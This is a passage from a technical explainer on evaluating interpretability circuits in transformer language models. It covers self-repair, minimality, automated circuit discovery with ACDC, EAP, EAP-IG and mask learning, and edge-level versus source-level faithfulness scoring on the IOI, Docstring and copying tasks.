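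Node patches do give some clues when B adds to the output instead of multiplying it. If B = A and the output is A + B, patching A lowers the output by 2 and patching B lowers it by 1, so B cannot account for all of A's effect. But the node results do not show whether the rest of that effect reaches the output directly or through another component that nobody has patched. If B weakens A's signal, as in the network with B = −0.5A, patching B raises the output, which would not happen if B only passed on a signal from A that raises the output.

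### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components sometimes partly compensate by changing their outputs. This is called self-repair, and the IOI circuit's Backup Name Movers are the best-known example.

Suppose A reads the prompt, and there is a backup head R. R outputs 0.7 if the prompt is clean and A is missing, and 0 otherwise. The output is A + R, which is 1 on the clean input.

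| Patch | A's contribution | R's contribution | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Node A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Edge from A to output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Edge from A to R | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.7 |

Patching node A makes it appear less than a third as important as its direct connection to the output. When only that connection is patched, R still receives the clean value of A, so R does not compensate.

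Self-repair can also distort a circuit's score. If a circuit includes A and R but omits the connection from A to R, edge-level evaluation blocks A's output from reaching R, so R switches on and the score is 170%. A circuit with A alone scores 100% on both tests. But Wang and colleagues also wanted a circuit to be complete, meaning that it should respond as the whole model does when researchers remove the same components from both. The circuit with A alone fails this check because removing A reduces the circuit's output to 0 but the model's only to 0.7. Niels and Iván, two researchers who examined these criteria in a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that a circuit needs all the backup heads to do well on completeness. They consider this requirement debatable.

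#### How large it is

The drop of only 5% after Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers is an extreme case of compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and saw other layers compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it redundancy. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the other layers made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so about 30% of the original component's effect usually remains visible.

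Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The model compensated, though imperfectly, for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

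More recent measurements suggest that the amount depends strongly on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the IOI task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zero-ablated the heads with the largest direct contributions to the right name until the removed contributions totaled roughly 0.8 logits, then measured the fall in the logit difference on 2,000 new prompts. The last column shows the share of the removed contribution that did not appear as a fall in the logit difference.

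| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The middle columns approximate an edge test and a node test of the same heads. The direct contribution is roughly what would be lost by patching only the heads' connections to the logits, apart from a change in the final normalisation. A node patch measures the fall in the logit difference. In the three smallest models, the node result is slightly negative, which would suggest that these heads do not help. When the researchers removed ten heads from every model instead, the share repaired fell from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest, though ten heads contributed different amounts in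 different models.

The larger models still have useful backups. In the 12B model, holding selected backup heads at their clean outputs increased the fall from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. The trend comes from one task with templated sentences, so it may not hold for other behaviours.

#### What the later heads respond to

Self-repair can come from heads that raise the correct answer's logit more or from heads that lower it less. The Negative Name Movers normally lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. If the Name Movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads suppress it less. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers of GPT-2 small and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. They found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Gupta and colleagues got a similar split in GPT-2 XL after ablating ten heads.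 Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from all the other heads and MLP blocks, with most of the rest due to normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues also compared removing the retrieval heads entirely with cutting only their connections to selected later heads. When they removed the heads, the backup heads raised their contributions to the right name. When they cut only the direct connections, the backup heads barely changed, or contributed slightly less, while the suppressing heads did respond and lowered the right name's logit less. The full ablation alone might suggest that the retrieval heads directly affect the backup heads, but the edge test suggests that the backup heads react to changes elsewhere in the network.

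It is also unclear whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components already oppose the signal in the unpatched model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this on GPT-2 small, they moved the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their clean values towards their values on a prompt with the two names exchanged. At each step they measured the contribution of each head in the last two layers. If a head switches on only after a large loss, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of seven of the ten heads changed almost linearly, and all seven opposed the Name Movers' signal. The response of Negative Name Mover 10.7 was seven times as steep as the next steepest.

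On this account, self-repair is a form of cancellation. The toy backup head also fits this account if A can take values between 0 and 1 and R = 0.7 − 0.7A on the clean prompt. When A is 1, R outputs 0 only because A's signal suppresses it. The connection from A to R is therefore active before anyone ablates A, and an edge patch can detect it.

The evidence for a straight line is decent but limited. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the results at three steps and used it to predict the results at intermediate steps. Only two of forty predictions missed by more than two standard errors. They acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves. In a separate task, judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 smaller units in four larger models also responded reliably, but 16 of those reinforced the signal instead of opposing it.

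Their results also leave open which heads read the Name Movers directly. The response of the other Negative Name Mover, 11.10, was curved, but became linear once they also moved head 10.7 to its exchanged-name values. Head 11.10 therefore seems to receive the Name Movers' signal mostly through 10.7. Across the ten heads, however, those whose query weights best matched what the Name Movers write tended to respond most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This is some evidence for direct connections in GPT-2 small, whereas the edge cuts in Pythia suggest indirect ones for the backup heads. The two studies used different models and different ablations, so both could be right.

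Measuring only the direct connection to the logits would avoid self-repair, but it would miss much of a circuit. The Duplicate Token Heads, for instance, write their output at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word from a later position, so their output has no direct effect on that prediction. Kramár and colleagues point out that, in general, measuring direct effects cannot find components that contribute only through other components.

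### Minimality can change with the level of detail

Researchers usually want a circuit to be minimal, containing only what the behaviour needs. Wang and colleagues checked this one component at a time. A component passes if removing it substantially changes the score, either from the whole circuit or after removing at least one set of other components.

Niels and Iván show that describing a circuit in finer detail can hide parts that it can do without. In their example, one component does the whole task, and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel in the final sum. If we treat the cancelling pair as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the circuit is not minimal. If we treat them as two nodes, removing either one shifts the output by 1 and makes the result wrong. Every component then passes the test, so the circuit counts as minimal even though the pair is still useless.

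Ablating nodes and ablating edges can disagree about which parts of a circuit are necessary. For example, suppose component T does the task and component O always outputs 1. A final component reads O through two separate connections, adding one and subtracting the other, so its output is T + O − O. Zero-ablating O never changes the output, whichever other components are missing, so a circuit that contains O is not minimal. But zero-ablating just one of O's two connections changes the output by 1, so each connection appears necessary when edges are ablated.

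With mean or resample ablation, both connections would look unnecessary, because O outputs 1 on every prompt. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should consider removing groups of parts as well as single ones. Testing groups is easy in these examples, but the 1,041 connections that Conmy and colleagues listed for the IOI circuit form about 10³¹³ possible groups, so researchers can check only a small sample.

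## How do automated methods such as ACDC choose connections?

Any subset of a model's connections could be the circuit for a task, and no search can try every subset. Automated methods instead test connections one at a time, estimate their effects from gradients, or adjust all of them together by optimisation. These approaches can keep different connections in the same model.

### How ACDC removes connections

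ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full model and removes connections that seem unimportant. It needs clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with a circuit that contains every connection.
2. Visit the output first, then each earlier component, moving back towards the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time. Run the model on the clean prompts with corrupted values in this connection and in every connection already removed.
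4. If the circuit's divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.

In symbols, for the current circuit H and a connection from w to v, ACDC removes the connection if

D(H without w → v) − D(H) < τ

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the full model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

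The rule limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total. With τ = 0.1, it would allow ten removals that each add 0.09, leaving a divergence of 0.9. Bayat Makou and colleagues print the rule without the subtraction, which would require the total to stay below τ. But they used a threshold of about 0.0016 for the smallest Pythia model and got a circuit with a divergence of 0.24, so their runs must also have compared each increase with τ.

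### Why the order of visits matters

Suppose components A, B, C and D all send their outputs to the final sum, and τ is 0.1. A and B carry the same information, and the model needs only one of them. Removing just A adds 0.02 to the divergence and removing just B adds 0.03, but removing both adds 0.60. C carries something that no other component does, and D carries almost nothing. If ACDC visits D first and A last, it makes these decisions:

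| Connection to output | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | remove |
| From C | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 | keep |
| From B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | remove |
| From A | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.57 | keep |

If ACDC visits A before B, it removes A because doing so only raises the divergence from 0.01 to 0.03. It then keeps B because removing B would raise the divergence from 0.03 to 0.61. This search returns B and C, while a search that visits B first returns A and C for the same model.

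Conmy and colleagues found the same thing in a toy transformer where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the connection from whichever head it tested first and kept the other. By default, ACDC visits later layers first and, within a layer, heads with higher index numbers first. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads of each layer in increasing order. A head's index number is only a label, so there is no reason in the model itself to prefer one order over the other.

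ACDC can also keep a useless pair of connections whose signals cancel, because it never tries removing them together.

ACDC therefore keeps a connection if removing it when tested would change the circuit's output too much. At that moment, the sending component still has all its own inputs, because ACDC has not yet reached earlier components. The search may remove some of those inputs later, so the connection can carry a different value in the finished circuit. A removed connection may be useless, or it may duplicate one that ACDC kept.

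### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

On the IOI task, ACDC's result depended on the threshold τ. With τ = 0.0575, it returned a circuit with nine heads, all from the published 26-head circuit. It left out the Negative Name Movers, which lower the right answer's logit. With τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 connections and found the Negative Name Movers, but it also included several heads outside the published circuit.

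The measure of behaviour also affects which connections ACDC keeps. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence, it did not find the Negative Name Movers at any threshold. Removing a head that suppresses the right answer raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises the logit difference discards it. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, including one that favours the right answer.

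### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, instead of running the model again for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this estimate into a way of selecting circuits. For a sender u and a receiver v,

score of u → v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient at v's input)

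The gradient is the rate at which a measure, such as the logit difference, changes as v's input changes. Both terms are vectors, and their dot product multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. EAP assumes that the gradient stays constant from the clean value to the corrupted one.

In the two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching, f₀ sends 2 to f₁ on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. f₁ squares the value it receives, which is 3 on the clean input, so the gradient there is 2 × 3 = 6. EAP scores the connection −2 × 6 = −12, but patching it changes the output by −8. EAP scores the direct connection from f₀ to the output −2 × 1 = −2, which is exactly right because the network adds this term.

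The error can be large in a real model. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with actual patching on the Docstring task, in which a small transformer completes Python documentation. The R² was only 0.27, so a straight-line fit to one explained about a quarter of the variation in the other. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. To select a circuit, EAP only needs to rank the important connections above the others, so it can succeed with inaccurate estimates. The hand-found circuits are imperfect, though, and may include connections that the model doesn't need.

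### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

EAP fails when the measure is flat around the clean value but changes further away. Suppose a receiver outputs its input up to a maximum of 1, and its only sender gives it 2. Corrupting the sender to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a tiny change around 2 has no effect because the receiver is saturated, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the connection a score of 0.

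KL divergence causes the same problem for every connection. The unpatched model has zero divergence from itself, and divergence can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum and all gradients there are zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as logit difference, although Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for ACDC.

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to deal with flat gradients. It replaces the gradient on the clean input with an average over m inputs between the corrupted and clean ones:

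blended input k = corrupted input + (k/m) × (clean input − corrupted input), for k = 1, 2, …, m

The method blends the vectors that represent the tokens, since the words themselves can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, so the model runs forwards and backwards five times instead of once. This still takes far less computation than patching every connection.

In the example with the saturated receiver, the five blended inputs give the receiver 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first two and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.4. The score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. The table compares the scores for three toy connections.

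| Connection | Effect of patching it alone | EAP | EAP-IG with five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ to f₁, which squares its input | −8 | −12 | −7.2 |
| One sender giving 2 to a receiver with a maximum of 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Either of two senders giving 1 each to the same kind of receiver | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the receiver needs only one of the two senders. Patching either one alone has no effect, as EAP correctly predicts, but a circuit that omits both would fail. EAP-IG gives both senders a nonzero score because its blended inputs weaken them together. ACDC would keep one sender, EAP would select neither, and EAP-IG could select both.

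As the number of steps increases, the EAP-IG score in the first row approaches −6, halfway between the effect of noising that connection (−8) and the effect of denoising it (−4, with the same sign convention). EAP-IG is therefore not simply a more accurate estimate of an edge patch. Blending changes the whole prompt, so the gradients are computed while other parts of the model are partly corrupted too.

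### From scores to a circuit

Both kinds of score still have to be turned into a circuit. Syed and colleagues do this by keeping the k connections with the largest absolute scores. This can keep a connection into a component but none out of it, so the information it carries never reaches the model's output. It can also keep a connection from a component whose own inputs have all been removed, so the connection carries only a corrupted value.

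Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search, which they found produces more faithful circuits than keeping the k highest-scoring connections. They then repeatedly delete components that have no selected input or no selected output. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and on many of the tasks they were more faithful. Circuits built from the measured effects of patching each connection were sometimes more faithful than either, so some of the lost faithfulness comes from the gradient approximation.

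Both methods keep connections with large estimated effects. EAP estimates each effect around the clean run, where every other connection is intact, and EAP-IG estimates it along a path where the whole prompt changes. In a finished circuit, thousands of connections carry corrupted values while the selected ones stay clean. Neither method tests a connection under those conditions, so researchers still need to measure the circuit's faithfulness.

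### Learning a mask over connections

Another approach treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Each connection gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the sender's ordinary output reaches the receiver:

input from u to v = mask × current output of u + (1 − mask) × corrupted output of u

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to minimise

divergence from the full model + λ × number of connections kept

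where λ is the price of keeping a connection. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

ACDC can be seen as a greedy way to lower the same total. It removes a connection when the divergence rises by less than τ, so if λ equals τ, every removal lowers the total. But a greedy search can stop short of the minimum. In the example with components A to D and a penalty of 0.1 for each one kept, ACDC returned A and C when it visited B first, for a total of 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. A perfect optimiser would return B and C, for a total of 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.23, although gradient descent may not find that minimum either.

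According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, one such method, Edge Pruning, found GPT-2 circuits with less than half as many connections as equally faithful circuits found by ACDC or EAP. Its developers also applied it to a model with 13 billion parameters. Mask learning does not visit connections in sequence, but its result depends on the learning rate, the starting values of the masks, and λ.

Optimisation can also find a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform. Conmy and colleagues shuffled weights inside a small model so that it no longer did its task, then searched it for circuits that would reproduce the original model's predictions. An ideal method should fail to find any. Subnetwork Probing, which learns masks over components, partly succeeded, most clearly with zero ablation, and so did HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which scores components by their gradients, when used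 with zero ablation. All the methods did better on the intact model, so they do pick up real structure. But a mask can also select connections because their combination happens to give the right output once the rest are ablated.

Mask learning selects a set of connections that work well together. A connection's mask value doesn't show how much that connection matters by itself, and a connection with a mask of 0 may duplicate one that the optimiser kept.

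### Turning component scores into connections

Subnetwork Probing and HISP originally chose components. Conmy and colleagues turned the chosen components into circuits by joining every pair, which can add connections that the model doesn't use.

Changing the cutoff may not fix this. Suppose the importance scores of A, B and C are 5, 4 and 1, and the model uses the connection from A to C but not the one from A to B. With a cutoff of 3, only A and B are selected, so the circuit includes the unused connection between them. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 adds the connection from A to C but doesn't remove the unused one, because any cutoff low enough to include C also includes B.

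Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the hand-found circuit for the Docstring task has 37 connections. Connecting its eight heads to each other and to the input and output in every possible way gives 464 connections, about a third of the 1,377 in the whole model.

Component scores are safer as a way to narrow the search. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first scores attention heads by their weights and by how much their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. It combines the heads selected this way with those kept by an ordinary pruning method, then runs path patching on these heads alone. The first stage cut the search space by 56% on average, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching the full model. Because APP's score uses a head's activations rather than its effect on the output, it can keep a head whose effects along different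 routes cancel, which a filter based on node patching would discard.

### Tests on models with known programs

When a method disagrees with a hand-found circuit, the test can't show which of them is wrong. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, avoids this problem because researchers know what the program does. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP on two Tracr models: Reverse, which reverses a list, and X-Proportion, the model from the earlier comparison of zero and resample ablation.

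Each method's score is the area under a curve that plots how many real connections the method finds against how many false ones it includes, across a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 1. ACDC scored 0.68 on X-Proportion and 0.20 on Reverse with resample ablation, and 1 on both with zero ablation.

Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the reference circuits, which contained the connections a model needs under zero ablation. The searches instead used resample ablation or an approximation to it, which makes a connection that carries only token positions look unnecessary.

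Miller and colleagues adapted Subnetwork Probing to learn a mask for each connection and HISP to score each connection, which makes the adapted HISP essentially EAP. These versions still did not fully match the original reference circuits. When they replaced those references with the connections needed under resample ablation, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC already patched connections, so only its reference had to change.

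Miller and colleagues also compared node and edge versions of all three methods against the new references. X-Proportion shows why a node version that joins every pair of nodes is at a disadvantage. The model uses four nodes: the input, an MLP block, an attention head and the output. Under resample ablation, it needs only the three connections that link them in that order. Joining every pair gives six connections, so half are false even when the nodes are exactly right.

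Perfect recovery on these models is a modest achievement because each one runs a single short program and has few components, whereas trained models have many overlapping and redundant routes.

### ACDC and EAP-IG on larger models

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to compare ACDC and EAP-IG on Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with new ones, so there is nothing to copy.

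They built EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections as each ACDC circuit, then ablated every connection outside each circuit and measured how often the circuit still predicted the target. Across the four models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%. The table gives average accuracies. The last column shows the smallest tested EAP-IG circuits that kept at least half of the full model's accuracy, allowing for rounding.

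| Pythia model | Share of connections ACDC kept | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | EAP-IG accuracy in a larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12.3% | 92% | 15% | 49% with 2 times as many connections |
| 410M | 4.4% | 96% | 9% | 58% with 3 times as many |
| 1B | 9.1% | 93% | 6% | 58% with 3 times as many |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 88% | 2% | 60% with 5 times as many |

This seems to conflict with results from MIB, a 2025 benchmark that uses both synthetic and pretrained models. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs performs best on average there, and that other gradient-based methods are competitive.

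How they built the EAP-IG circuits may explain part of the result. They kept the highest-scoring connections, which can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces, instead of using the greedy search that Hanna and colleagues recommend, so the experiment tests EAP-IG scores together with a weak selection rule. The comparison also favours ACDC because ACDC set the circuit size and tests each removal with all the earlier removals in place, much as the final evaluation does. The study covers only one task in one family of models. It is strong evidence that ranking connections separately can fail badly, but weaker evidence that EAP-IG scores themselves are poor.

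ACDC's advantage required a lot of computing time. A single search took about 80 seconds on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and up to 3.5 hours on the 1B model. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest. On the Docstring task, this combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. However, EAP may discard a connection into a saturated receiver before ACDC can test it.

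## What happens to a circuit's score when only its stated connections are kept?

Researchers have scored a few circuits twice, once by ablating the components outside the circuit and once by ablating every connection that the circuit doesn't list. The two scores can differ by tens of percentage points. Miller and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 for the IOI and Docstring circuits, which other researchers had found by hand. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues made the same comparison for connections that ACDC had selected in five Pythia models.

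### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% comes from a test that left the unlisted connections between the circuit's heads intact. Some of these run from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers. In the explanation, only the Induction Heads use what the Previous Token Heads write at "went". But a Name Mover at the final "to" computes a key and a value at every earlier position, including "went", so it can read the same information directly. The Negative Name Movers can also read the output of Name Movers in earlier layers, although the explanation doesn't connect them.

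Miller and colleagues also ablated these unlisted connections. They still used averages from three-name prompts and kept each head active only at the token positions the circuit specifies. The typical score rose to close to 150%.

Only part of the rise from 87% to 150% comes from keeping connections instead of heads. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, while the 150% comes from percentages calculated separately for each prompt, which tend to be higher. The two studies also averaged activations over different sets of three-name prompts, and the score increases with the size of that set. But when Miller and colleagues scored heads and connections under the same settings, connections still scored substantially higher.

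Wang and colleagues treated MLP blocks as part of the route between two heads, so their explanation doesn't specify which connections into and out of each block belong to the circuit. Anyone who scores the circuit by its connections has to choose which ones to include, and that choice could change the score.

### Why a score above 100% is a mismatch

A circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does, not do the task better, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives a perfect circuit a faithfulness of exactly 1, or 100%. A circuit that scored 150% would have an average IOI logit difference of 5.34 instead of the model's 3.56, making "Mary" about 209 times as probable as "John" instead of 35 times. A score of 50% would be equally far from the model's logit difference and would make "Mary" about 6 times as probable.

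A score of 150% also means that the ablated connections, taken together, reduced the logit difference. The explanation therefore leaves out part of how the model produces its answer. Hanna and colleagues similarly say that a complete circuit has to include components that inhibit the model's performance. Miller and colleagues call the IOI result concerning because ablating connections at the specified token positions is the test that best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

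Neither study tested which connections are responsible. The connections from the Name Movers to the Negative Name Movers are one plausible candidate. Cutting them would leave the Name Movers' support for "Mary" intact but could weaken the Negative Name Movers' opposition to it. The connections from the Name Movers to the Backup Name Movers are another candidate, because the backup heads might contribute more if they no longer received the Name Movers' signal. Gupta and colleagues' edge cuts in Pythia hint at the first candidate, because the suppressing heads responded to the cuts and the backup heads barely did, but GPT-2 small may behave differently.

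Scores can go much higher than 150%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined how models read sentences that are ambiguous at first. The circuit for one type of sentence scored 348%, and the circuit for another scored 20%. Both circuits were meant to include components that favour either reading, so looking for components with opposing effects does not guarantee that a circuit will balance them as the model does.

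### Variation between prompts

An average near 100% can also hide large errors. If a circuit scores 40% on one prompt and 160% on another, the average is 100%, but the circuit matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the IOI circuit varied widely across prompts even when they ablated heads, as in the original test. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

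The most extreme scores probably result more from dividing by a small number than from the circuit itself. If the full model's logit difference on some prompt is only 0.01 in favor of "Mary" and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. Such prompts can dominate the mean score, which is a good reason to report the median. But they can't explain why scores vary so much across the middle half of the prompts.

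Some of the variation is systematic. Miller and colleagues found higher scores for prompts that begin "When John and Mary went" than for prompts that begin "When Mary and John went", with John as the repeated name in both. The circuit's supposed procedure does not depend on which name comes first, so the difference suggests that name order affects either something outside the circuit or the damage that the ablation does. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on certain ordinary inputs.

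Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case too. This applies whether the test patches connections or components. If an edge-level score of 100% came from errors that cancel out, it would not show that the connections are right.

### The Docstring circuit

The Docstring circuit's edge-level score was lower or higher than its original score, depending on the ablation value. The circuit belongs to a transformer with four attention layers and no MLP blocks, so there is no uncertainty about MLP connections. The model's task is to name a function's arguments in order. For example, if the arguments include "file", "run" and "client", and the documentation has already covered "file" and "run", the model should continue with "client".

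Heimersheim and Janiak described the circuit and its connections in 2023, but they tested it by ablating heads. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its output on a prompt with different argument names. The circuit then gave the right argument on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

Miller and colleagues instead ablated the unlisted connections. The circuit did worse than in the original test when they used resample ablation, as that test had, and better when they used mean ablation. Only the resample result isolates the effect of ablating connections rather than heads, because the mean ablation comparison also changes the ablation value.

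Heimersheim and Janiak also specified the token positions at which each part of the circuit works, but they did not use them in their test. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at those positions, the score changed considerably for both heads and connections. They interpret the low scores to mean that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. A list of connections can therefore correctly identify which heads communicate while being wrong about the positions at which they do so.

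The ablation value can greatly affect the score, as Miller and colleagues show with a circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B. The model's task is to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Ablating the whole model with averages gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Ablating it with values from a corrupted prompt gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so every ablated connection carries evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with corrupted-prompt values. This does not refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a full circuit.

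Something similar may happen in the Docstring circuit. With resample ablation, the unlisted connections carry information about a specific set of other argument names. Averages mix many names together, so they should not strongly favour any one. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Scoring the same connections both ways

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare two scores, which they call edge-level and source-level. For a circuit C, a sender u and a receiver v, the rules are:

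- **Edge-level:** v receives u's ordinary output if C contains the connection u → v. Otherwise it receives u's corrupted output.
- **Source-level:** v receives u's ordinary output if C contains any connection out of u. Otherwise it receives u's corrupted output.

In set notation, let E be all the model's connections. The components that have at least one outgoing connection in C are

V_C = {u : (u, v) ∈ C for some v}

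and source-level evaluation keeps the connections

C⁺ = {(u, v) ∈ E : u ∈ V_C}

The source-level score of C is therefore the edge-level score of the larger circuit C⁺. In both cases, accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the model's most probable next word is correct.

C⁺ can be much larger than C. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP block. A head in the first layer can send its output to 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and to the logits, which makes 23 × 17 + 1 = 392 connections. If a circuit includes just one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 392.

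Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task from the earlier comparison of ACDC and EAP-IG. The model has to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC on five kinds of prompts, which differed in how common their words were. With three samples of each kind and five models, this gave 75 circuits.

Their largest reported gap, 85 percentage points, comes from the "universal core" (the connections that ACDC selected for all five kinds of prompts), not from these complete circuits. The table gives average accuracies.

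| Pythia model | Full model | Complete circuit, edge-level | Core, edge-level | Core, source-level | Gap for the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 49.4% | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% | 21.8 points |
| 160M | 95.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% | 33.6 points |
| 410M | 98.8% | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% | 47.5 points |
| 1B | 98.7% | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57.4 points |
| 1.4B | 97.9% | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85.0 points |

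In the largest model, the core answers only about one prompt in eight correctly when only its own connections are kept. With source-level evaluation, its accuracy is within two points of the full model's in all five cases, so this score gives almost no indication that the core is missing anything.

The complete circuits keep 84% to 98% of the full model's accuracy on the same edge-level test, even though in the larger models they too contain only a small share of the connections. A small set of connections can therefore score well on this test. The core scores poorly because it lacks connections that the complete circuits have.

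For the complete circuits, the gap must be much smaller in the four larger models because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Source-level evaluation could add at most about 4 points to the average for the 410M model and 12 points for the 1.4B model. Smaller gaps are expected here because ACDC chose the circuits with a test that already ablates individual connections. The large gaps therefore show how badly source-level evaluation can overrate an incomplete circuit, but not how much it overrates a typical ACDC circuit.

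The gap grows with model size for a similar reason. The core contains about 74% of a circuit's connections in the smallest model but about 27% in the largest, where it has roughly 600 of the model's 80,581 connections. These few connections still involve many components, and source-level evaluation restores everything those components send. Model size itself may not be the cause, because the five models also differ in number of layers and heads and in how well they do the task.

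The evidence for these gaps comes from one artificial task and one family of models. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated some of their analyses on subject–verb agreement, but not the source-level comparison.

#### What changes with other ablation values

The comparison above uses resample ablation. With zero ablation, edge-level accuracy in the three largest models fell to at most 0.5%, while source-level accuracy was between 35% and 90%. This gap is harder to interpret because edge-level evaluation replaces more connections, so unnatural replacement values would do more damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the drop in edge-level accuracy to zeros pushing the model's activations far outside their normal range.

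Mean ablation gave intermediate results. The complete circuits had edge-level accuracies between 14% and 68%, compared with 42% to 96% under resample ablation. In the Docstring circuit, by contrast, connections scored better with mean ablation. One likely reason is that ACDC selected the copying circuits using resample ablation, so it may have dropped connections that matter only under mean ablation.

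### How close source-level scoring is to the original IOI test

Source-level evaluation and the test that Wang and colleagues used follow the same basic rule. Both replace everything that excluded components send and keep everything that included components send to one another. Source-level evaluation also keeps connections from included components to excluded ones, but this doesn't affect the output because the test replaces everything the excluded components send on.

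Source-level evaluation is therefore a form of node-level evaluation, and the two tests differ only in other respects:

| | Wang and colleagues | Source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit to keep or ablate | a head at one token position | a head or MLP block at all positions |
| Replacement | average over three-name prompts with the same sentence template | value from one corrupted prompt |
| MLP blocks | never ablated | ablated if outside the circuit |
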